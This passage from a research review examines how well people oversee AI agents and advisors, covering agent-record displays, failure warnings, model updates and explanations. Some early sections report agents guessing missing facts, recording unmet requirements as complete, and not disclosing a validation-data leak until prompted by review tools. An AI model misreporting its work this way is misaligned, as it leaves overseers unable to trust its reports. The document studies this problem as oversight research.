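AI agents based on language models now do work that is far harder to review than a game. In the user study in *Atlas* (2026), agents worked on research questions for 84 minutes on average, and a typical run produced 170 documents and other items. The paper's software lets people step through a run and see which options the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with its recorded reasons. On average, an agent put off 22 options and ruled out 6. Some of these choices are much like critical states, because an early decision about which data to use can change the final conclusion.

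In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check the work of a web-browsing agent. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company each asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of those six people noticed.

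The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were different for each kind of summary, so the comparison is rough. Participants' comments suggest that many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's general approach looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the approach but not the mistakes in carrying it out, which may explain why it did badly.

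In the final study, a new display added the requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record, with links to the relevant steps. Another 12 people each checked four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. People judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% without it, a difference of two answers out of 48. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 without it.

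The new display didn't help people catch more errors. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came from no longer rejecting correct answers. When they missed an error, they rated their confidence higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Together these results are worrying, though the study was small.

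The display had the same weakness as critical states. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the notes by hand, but based them on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, participants saw a green tick beside it. The researchers suspect these ticks made participants more confident.

One solution is to have a different model look for the important decisions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this on 100 real sessions in which users had objected to something a programming agent did. They gave eight language models the record of each session up to just before the objection and asked them to identify decisions that the user should check. The best score was 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a model's answer matched the decision the user objected to.

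The models did worse on longer records. Without help in organizing the record, three of them found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest, where users most need help. Sun and colleagues also developed software that groups related steps and links them to the evidence, which raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points. In five research tasks, a programming agent with this software reported problems that it had not disclosed without it, such as a performance gain that came from training on the validation data. But the researchers did not test whether people make better judgements when a model marks the decisions for them.

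## Does it help to tell people where a system fails?

With critical states, people have to find a system's errors themselves. When developers already know where a system fails, they can tell its users, for example that a diagnostic program is unreliable for patients over 80, or that a car's lane-keeping works poorly in heavy rain. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, this gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others. But the information helps only if people remember it, recognize the cases it covers and have something better to rely on then.

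### What makes errors easy to predict

Some systems' errors are much easier to describe than others'. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital is wrong only about older patients with high blood pressure. A doctor can remember that rule. She would find it harder to keep track of the program's errors if it were also wrong about younger patients with low blood pressure, or if it were wrong about only some of the older patients and she couldn't tell which. If she misjudges the boundary, she will accept some wrong predictions and reject some right ones.

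The researchers tested this with a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not, and players recruited online could accept its answer or press a button that always gave the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players could learn which objects Marvin got wrong but not how to judge the objects themselves.

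Players usually got better with practice, but not steadily. For one player, Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too. After one more mistake on a red circle, she worked out that colour didn't matter and made few errors from then on. This took about 45 objects. Telling her that Marvin fails on small circles might have spared her this trial and error, although the experiment didn't test that.

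Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule (such as red squares) than when they followed two (red squares or small circles). They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. But with the same number of visible features, players did better when a single rule included more of those features, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

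Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt players' performance the most. Players still improved when Marvin erred on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on other objects. But when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

The payments may explain part of this. If Marvin never errs outside the rule, accepting its answer there always earns 4 cents. If it errs 15% of the time, accepting earns only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average. Accepting is still the right choice, but players gain little from it and sometimes lose 16 cents unpredictably.

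The experiment probably makes people look better at learning than they are. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove those who weren't trying, but some of the discarded players may have tried and never found the rule. The players also had a button that always gave the right answer, which few workers have. Still, the comparison between kinds of error is useful for developers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a slightly less accurate system can be the better choice if people find its errors easier to predict.

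### Specific warnings and general ones

Players in the game had to discover Marvin's weakness for themselves. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants controlled a changing process with an AI's support. Some were told in advance about a specific situation in which the AI could make errors. They performed better than the others, particularly when the AI did err. Once people had used the system, the warning made no difference to how much they trusted it.

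This is what we would hope for from such a warning. People who simply relied less on the AI would also have coped better with its errors, but they would have lost some of its help the rest of the time. That help was valuable, since people did better with AI support than without it in the second, more demanding experiment.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments on a broader kind of disclosure, "behavior descriptions", which explain how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, including its accuracy, common patterns and likely failures. These descriptions could improve people's performance with the AI, again without a significant effect on trust, but the benefit depended on the task. A description adds little if the failures are already obvious or if people can't correct the AI once they know it is wrong. For example, telling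 a birdwatcher that an app confuses two species of warbler helps little if the birdwatcher can't tell them apart either.

General warnings seem to be much less useful. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau, in which people sorted geometric shapes or decided whether images were real or AI-generated. They had advice from an AI that became less accurate during the task. Telling some participants to question every suggestion hardly affected how they used the advice and, if anything, made them perform worse.

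Telling people to be sceptical doesn't help them distinguish an aid's right suggestions from its wrong ones, because it gives them no information about which are wrong. Similarly, knowing that they had to verify the aid's instructions made little difference to how many errors Skitka's participants made.

Explaining why an automated aid might err can lead people to trust it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve the trust.

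This seems to contradict the results of Rieger and colleagues, but the two kinds of information may have different effects. Knowing why an aid makes mistakes can make each one seem understandable, and so easier to forgive, without helping anyone notice the next, whereas knowing where it makes them gives people a reason to check particular cases. A developer who wants to improve how people rely on an aid should therefore test whether they can identify its mistakes after reading a warning, because trust could rise or fall whether or not the warning worked.

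### Teaching with chosen examples

The weaknesses of many systems are hard to describe in a short sentence, so Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) taught people with examples. They assumed that a person facing a new case will treat the AI as she did in the most similar case she remembers. Their method uses this assumption to select a small set of examples that should lead her to rely on the AI in the right cases. She works through the examples with the AI's answers and tries to draw a general lesson from each.

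In a test on questions that required people to combine several facts, this teaching improved the performance of those who drew the right lessons. That is weaker evidence than a gain for everyone, because they may have been better at the task anyway. Examples also don't show how widely a lesson applies. The player who distrusted only small red circles had drawn a correct but too narrow lesson from her first losses. Adding a sentence about what the examples have in common might prevent this.

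### Instructions for drivers

Partly automated cars are a harder test, because the driver has to notice a failure while the car is moving and may have only seconds to respond. Level 2 automation steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Few drivers receive any training from the dealer. Most learn from brochures, manuals or trial and error.

Researchers in Japan tested whether a five-minute briefing would help. They recruited 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation and randomly assigned each to one of three briefings. In the minimal briefing, drivers learned only that the car could drive itself but that they had to monitor the road and respond to alerts. Another briefing explained the system's capabilities, including how its cameras detect other vehicles. The third emphasized its limits, such as rain or fog that could impair its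 sensors and delay an alert. Everyone then supervised the car at about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway for 15 minutes. At the end, the vehicle in front braked too hard for the automation to handle, and an alert told the driver to take over.

| | Minimal briefing | Capabilities | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the briefing (0–100) | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| Trust after the briefing | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
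| Trust after the drive | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Mind-wandering during the drive (0–100) | 27.5 | 28.7 | 38.8 |
| Median time to take over | 2.7 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Trust rose in every group, and the briefings did not reliably change how much it rose (p = 0.51). Among drivers told about the system's limits, average trust was slightly higher after the briefing than before it, and by the end it was the highest of the three groups. These drivers also reported the most mind-wandering, though the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

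The briefings had more effect on what drivers did. Drivers who had learned about capabilities spent more time looking at the car's display, although the main measures of how people scanned the road did not differ. The drivers who had learned about capabilities also took over about 0.6 seconds sooner than those who had learned about limits (p = 0.015), a time in which a car at 80 km/h travels about 14 metres.

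These results don't mean that drivers should hear only about capabilities. The capabilities group had only 15 members and was not reliably faster than the group with the minimal briefing (p = 0.14). The briefings on capabilities and limits also overlapped, since both mentioned that bad weather could impair the system. More importantly, bad weather didn't cause the failure. Drivers who had learned to watch for rain and fog had an uneventful drive in good conditions, and some may have concluded that they could relax. The experiment therefore doesn't show how drivers would have done if the warning had been about sudden braking.

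Other evidence suggests that what drivers hear beforehand can affect how quickly they respond. Körber and colleagues (2018) raised some drivers' trust and lowered others', and those with raised trust took longer to respond in a dangerous situation.

### Why knowing a limit is not enough

The drivers in Japan had an alert, but in a simulator experiment in Wisconsin, 24 people had to notice the failure themselves. Over six drives, the automation stopped correctly at every stop sign. Drivers pressed the brake pedal when they thought the car was going too fast and the accelerator when they thought it was too slow. The pedals had no effect on the car, but the researchers used the presses to measure trust without relying on a questionnaire. On the seventh drive, the car failed to brake for a stop sign.

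Of the 23 drivers in the analysis, 18 pressed the brake before the stop line. The other five pressed it only after crossing the line, or not at all. These five had rated their trust in the reliable automation higher than the others (2.42 against 1.68, p = 0.017), but with only five people in one group, this is suggestive at best. The researchers also found a strong relationship between earlier use of the brake and faster responses in one cluster of eight drivers. However, their statistical method had grouped drivers by how well they fitted such a relationship, so a close fit within a cluster is weaker evidence.

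These drivers had no warning, and the researchers had told them that the car was fully self-driving and would stop at intersections. But even a driver who had been warned that the car sometimes misses stop signs would have to see the sign, remember the warning and realize that the car wasn't slowing down. After six drives without a failure, she would also have less reason to expect one.

The sign of this failure was that the car didn't slow down, and it is hard to notice something not happening. Drivers had experienced the automation's three driving styles, the most cautious of which began to slow about 290 metres before the stop line. When the car didn't slow at that point, they couldn't be sure whether it was failing or would brake later. By the time the difference was obvious, they had much less room to stop.

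People have more time to act on what they know about a system's weaknesses when it only gives advice on a screen. A radiologist who knows that a program misses small fractures can look for them again before she signs the report, and the program can display a reminder beside the relevant scans. A driver has that time only if the car detects that it has reached a known limit and warns her early enough. Otherwise she has to watch the road all the time, which is the effort that automation is supposed to save her.

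### Failures that nobody has found yet

Developers can warn users only about failures they know of, and users may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the system is safe. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this danger in *Beyond Predictions*. They asked 272 people to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

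The researchers built a second model to predict where the AI would fail. It was a decision tree, which sorts people into groups through a series of splits on traits such as age or education. One group of participants saw the AI's answer about each person along with its accuracy on similar people. A second group saw the answer with the AI's own confidence, a third saw it and was told only that the AI was right 80% of the time overall, and a fourth saw just the answer.

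The tree that mapped the AI's errors was not very accurate. It correctly identified only 66% of the AI's answers as right or wrong, on data balanced so that guessing would score 50%. One likely reason is that the researchers built the tree from the AI's mistakes on its own training data, where the AI was right 90% of the time, and a system can fail in other ways on new cases. The tree also had 517 nodes, far too many for anyone to remember. Showing a single figure for each case avoided that problem.

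The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people in the main task. The researchers chose these cases so that the figure fell below 80% in four of them, which was a useful warning, and was misleadingly high in the other four. The table shows how the extra information changed the odds that participants would follow the AI, compared with seeing only its answers.

| | AI's confidence shown | Accuracy on similar people shown |
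|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 2.1 times the odds | 2.2 times the odds |
| AI was wrong, and the figure was low | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| AI was wrong, but the figure was high | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

People used the information sensibly, so they did better where it was good and worse where it was bad. Across all eight errors, these effects roughly cancelled out, and neither group followed wrong advice reliably less often than people who saw only the answers. More complete information about the AI's errors would have helped more, and less complete information could have done harm. This is only indirect evidence about written lists of weaknesses, because a high accuracy figure is more explicitly reassuring than a list that leaves something out.

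The overall benefit was small. People who worked alone were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only the AI's answers, 81.5% for those who also saw its accuracy on similar cases, and 82.5% for those who also saw its confidence. People given either kind of extra information did reliably better than those who worked alone, but Behzad and colleagues collected the data from people working alone in a separate batch and did not randomly assign people between that group and the others. The 2.5-point advantage of seeing accuracy on similar cases over seeing only the answers is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck. The accuracy figures also helped no more than ordinary confidence scores, which most systems can produce without a second model.

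To be honest about where a system fails, developers should also disclose how thoroughly they looked for failures. If they report that they tested a program on 5,000 patients, only 40 of them children, a paediatrician can see that the lack of known failures means little for her patients, even if the program made no mistakes on the 40.

### When an update changes the errors

Even a complete list of a system's failures can become wrong when the system is updated. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that a program is reliable for elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. If the doctor still trusts the program for those patients, they could be harmed by its mistakes.

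In a test with the Marvin game, players judged 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. When the new version made no new errors, players earned more than they would have without an update. When it made errors on objects it had previously got right, they earned less, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The game's payments show how an improvement can have this effect. Suppose a player knows exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong. The update reduces the errors to 15, but in one version of it, 10 of those are on objects Marvin used to get right.

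| | Earnings per 100 objects if she keeps her old rule | Earnings once she learns the new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 320 cents | – |
| After an update with no new errors | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| After an update with ten new errors | 120 cents | 340 cents |

Each new error in an area where the user trusts the system costs her 20 cents, because she loses 16 instead of earning 4. Each old error that the update fixes gains her only 4 cents, and only after she learns of the fix. The exact amounts depend on the game's payments, but wherever mistakes do a lot of harm and checking takes fairly little effort, users need to hear about new weaknesses more urgently than about new strengths.

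Updating a model can introduce many new errors. In one study, researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more examples were more accurate overall, but they were right in only 40% to 76% of the cases that the earlier models had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so a typical update probably introduces fewer new errors than this.

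Developers can reduce the problem by changing how they train the new version. Training normally minimizes a measure of error, called the loss, without regard to what the old version did. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes training put more weight on avoiding new errors. In their tests, avoiding some new errors reduced accuracy only slightly, but avoiding most of them made the new version noticeably less accurate. Whatever balance developers choose, they can run both versions on the same test cases and list those that only the old version got right. Users could then learn about these new errors before they rely on the update.

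## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation is information shown with the advice about why the system gave it. Unlike a warning, an explanation might help people catch failures that nobody has found yet. If the reasons make no sense, a person can reject the advice without knowing anything about the system's record.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose an AI system classifies a used car priced at €15,000 as overpriced. A feature importance explanation shows which facts influenced that answer most. It might show that the mileage counted heavily against the car and that its age counted slightly in its favour. When the input is text, the explanation usually highlights the most influential words. LIME, a popular method, makes small changes to the case, records how the system's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

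Another approach is to show examples, such as three similar cars that sold for less. If the system is a simple formula, its developers can also show exactly how it calculated its answer, including how many euros it deducts for every 10,000 kilometres.

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. These explanations are easy to read, but a model may produce them after it has reached an answer, and they need not reflect how it got there. Some models also generate a long reasoning trace before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that even these traces don't reliably describe the model's computations.

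All of these methods are used in the hope that flawed reasons will expose flawed advice, and sometimes they do. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a medical model whose visible workings revealed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts suspected that the model had learned a spurious pattern because they knew enough medicine to find this odd. Explanations can help people reject wrong advice only if wrong advice comes with worse reasons than right advice does, and if people notice the difference and act on it.

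### Explanations for used-car prices

Mishra and colleagues measured the effect of written explanations separately in their experiment on used-car prices. Half of the 240 participants saw a one- or two-sentence explanation with the AI's verdict. Some participants in each half also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. Each participant judged 16 cars, and the AI was right about 12 of them.

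| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations reliably increased acceptance of right advice (p = 0.007), but they did not help people reject wrong advice. People rejected it slightly less often when they saw explanations, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). This estimate is less precise than the one for right advice because people saw three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. The data are compatible with anything from a 31% decrease to a 20% increase in the odds of rejecting wrong advice.

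The explanations may not have given people much chance to spot a mistake. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write them in the role of an experienced car appraiser, and they barred explanations of the overall verdict from mentioning any conflict between the photographs and the specifications. Buyers who read one of these explanations read a confident argument for the verdict even when the verdict was wrong.

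### Better decisions without better discrimination

Mishra and colleagues report that explanations increased appropriate reliance, which they measured as the share of final decisions that were correct. This measure is the same as accuracy, which can rise just because people agree more often with a system that is usually right.

With explanations, people accepted right advice 4.7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, accuracy rose by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 2.9 points. If both increases had been 4.7 points, accuracy would still have risen by about 2.4 points. So most of the gain didn't require people to get better at telling right advice from wrong, and a direct test showed no reliable improvement in that ability (p ≈ 0.4).

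The separate verdicts on photographs and specifications are an even clearer example. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the overall verdict was correct. But seeing the two verdicts agree raised people's acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing them disagree had almost no effect.

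When people could see the agreement, the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice shrank from 8.3 to 5.0 points, but their accuracy rose. The middle row of this table gives the actual result, and the other rows give the accuracy we would expect if the AI were right more or less often and people responded in the same way.

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy with agreement hidden | Accuracy with agreement shown |
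|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 74.5% |

The display would make decisions less accurate if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. A company that tested the display with an accurate AI would see better decisions, and might not find out until the AI got worse that users had become less likely to catch its errors.

It was reasonable for people to find agreement reassuring, because two assessments that match are usually a better sign than two that conflict. Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had removed the link between agreement and accuracy, and they never learned the right answers, so they couldn't discover this by experience. But they may have treated the two verdicts as independent opinions, even though both came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

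### Earlier experiments

Several early studies concluded that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, who would have done even better by always following it. To give people a reason to think for themselves, the researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time.

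The researchers recruited 1,626 people. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted phrases or, for the logic questions, written arguments. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time with the AI's answer and confidence, a case of synergy. When they also saw highlights for the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

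This was partly because gains and losses cancelled out. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people with explanations did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on book reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the correct answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to trust it less.

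In the logic task, flawed reasons were unlikely to stand out because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each answer option, right or wrong, in a consistent style. Few people seem to have used explanations to look for flaws. When describing how they had used the AI, only about 5% of participants mentioned checking its reasoning against the explanation, while 9% mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

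Seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most saw a formula's estimate, and some of them also saw how the formula worked, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

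A formula like this gives wrong prices for unusual apartments. It values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one, because it doesn't account for how little use a single bedroom has for three bathrooms. People who could see the formula had all the information they needed to spot this, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to its inflated estimate than people who couldn't see it (p = 0.003). The second experiment found the same with prices more typical of the rest of the United States.

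When the visible formula used only two facts about each apartment, people became much better at predicting its estimates. However, on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than they followed a hidden formula that used eight facts.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined the experiments available by February 2022. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did 0.59 standard deviations better than people who worked alone. Their advantage over people who saw only the answer was 0.07 standard deviations across 11 comparisons (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The two averages come from partly different experiments, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from the answer rather than the explanation.

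Explanations may still matter in some cases, even though their average effect was near zero. Results varied enough that Schemmer and colleagues would expect the effect in a new experiment to lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. They also counted confidence scores as explanations, so not every comparison tested the effect of giving reasons. Because they analysed only accuracy, their results don't show whether explanations changed how often people accepted wrong advice.

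### Written reasons from language models

Language models can produce explanations as long as anyone wants, and longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5 and two other models, all now obsolete, were correct. In the second of their two experiments, they varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words and short ones had 34, while a third kind contained only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

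People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those without reasons. But the long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability, called discrimination, as the chance that a person would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone who is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% without reasons. The models' internal confidence scored about 75% to 78% in the first experiment, so it contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

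Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this failure. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has given an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer, so even a wrong answer comes with an assertive explanation. If so, explanations for wrong advice won't look much worse than explanations for right advice.

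Newer models' reasoning traces may be more informative, but the evidence is thin. Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were right. This balance makes the experiment easier to interpret than most, because accepting more answers of both kinds equally can't improve accuracy. (The figures for wrong answers follow from the paper's other results.)

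| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and an argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the traces and one-sided arguments were persuasive but not informative. Their figures for the traces don't fit this conclusion well. People who saw traces accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers only 2 points more often, so they look better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, and the difference between 54% and 60% is about 1.3 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The experiment is too small to show whether traces help, though it gives some evidence that people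 find them convincing.

A larger study, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people notice flawed reasoning. The researchers showed each of 800 people one image and description of a social situation, with an AI's moral verdict and its reasoning. They had planted a flaw in some of the reasoning, and asked participants whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

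| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.2 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.0 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.4 |

People caught most contradictions and inventions, and they agreed less with verdicts that rested on them. This gives some support to the idea that flawed reasons make people sceptical. But they missed most omissions, which Park and colleagues found to be the most common flaw in the reasoning that models produce without interference. People may also notice fewer flaws in everyday use, when nobody asks them whether there is an error.

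Readers who spot every flaw in an explanation may still reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. Park and colleagues paired each kind of reasoning with both right and wrong verdicts, as judged by the labels in their dataset, so bad reasoning didn't indicate that a verdict was wrong. Real systems can also reach right answers through bad arguments. How much a flaw in the reasoning should lower someone's trust depends on how often bad reasoning and wrong answers occur together, which users rarely know.

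### Why explanations make people agree

One possible reason that people accept more advice with explanations is that they find the arguments persuasive. This fits the logic questions, where each wrong option had a reasonable-sounding argument behind it. If so, the content of an explanation should also matter. However, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people assessed claims with an AI's help, different kinds of written explanation led to similar rates of over-reliance.

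People may instead take an explanation as a general sign of competence, without weighing its argument. This would explain the effect of length, and it fits the used-car experiment, where seeing two matching verdicts was enough to make people more willing to agree. Mishra and colleagues also cite research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust. The two mechanisms are hard to separate because longer explanations usually contain more arguments.

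In the study by Park and colleagues, a confident tone made people less likely to report errors in the AI's reasoning, but it did not reliably change their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the AI. The tone seems to have discouraged them from looking for mistakes without raising their opinion of the AI.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that seeing a model's formula made people worse at correcting its mistakes because of information overload. Someone studying the formula may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer had this effect. They may have noticed the unusual apartments before the formula could distract them.

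The fourth experiment tested this by telling some people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the model's formula corrected the model less, as before (p < 0.001). With the message, there was no difference for one apartment (p = 0.996) and a smaller difference, not statistically significant, for an even stranger one (p = 0.10). This supports the overload theory but doesn't prove it. The visible formula may instead have made the model seem more competent, and a prominent warning could have counteracted that too.

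Eye movements might help distinguish these theories. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The paper's interpretation is that the explanations reassured people. If so, those people should have accepted more of the AI's suggestions, but they did not reliably do so. The change in attention fits overload at least as well, since people who look less at a plan have less chance to notice its flaws.

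Overload is most plausible when an explanation is complicated and the case has a visible oddity that people could miss. It can't easily explain why people became more willing to accept ordinary, correct advice about used cars when the explanations were only a sentence or two long. Developers who simplify their explanations may therefore stop distracting people from the case, but even a short explanation can make wrong advice sound right.

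## When do explanations improve reliance?

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice if it gives them an easy way to check the answer. The explanations in most experiments don't do this. For example, someone who knows that mileage counted heavily against a used car still can't tell whether the car is overpriced. Researchers have also proposed, with weaker evidence, that explanations work better when people have a reason to study them or later learn whether the advice was right.

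### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. A person who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether the route crosses a wall, which is easier than solving the maze.

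Explanations can also make facts easy to check. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. Highlighting is much less useful for judging whether a film review is positive. An AI might wrongly classify a review as positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader would have to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake.

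Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In all five where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classified written arguments about long documents as unverifiable in a study where people did badly, but interactive arguments about long texts as verifiable in one where people did well.

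Even a very inaccurate AI can help if its right answers are easy to recognize. Suppose a person identifies 80% of pictures correctly and an AI only 10%, but she can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts its answer in those cases and relies on herself in the rest, so she is right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of cases.

Checking an AI's answer can often show that it is wrong without showing which answer is right. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may exist, so the person still has to solve the maze. Some answers can't be verified by the time the decision is due. Two loan applicants can look identical on paper, yet one repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, a banker should have followed the AI's advice on one and rejected the same advice on the other. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she followed whichever judgment,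 hers or the AI's, was more likely to be right given what she knew. This standard is fairer to the banker, but researchers can apply it only if they can estimate how likely each judgment was to be right.

An explanation can help people check an AI's answer without describing how the AI reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness (how closely an explanation reflects a model's computation) from utility (whether it helps people achieve their goals). A correct route through a maze is useful even if the AI found it by luck. A complete list of the weights in a large formula is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it to check a single answer.

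### The cost of checking

People may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as the result of this choice rather than as an unavoidable bias. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express a similar idea as a formula. Suppose a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer oneself costs λ in effort. A person who cares only about these payoffs will accept the AI's answer if

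chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that she would be right − λ / (γ + β).

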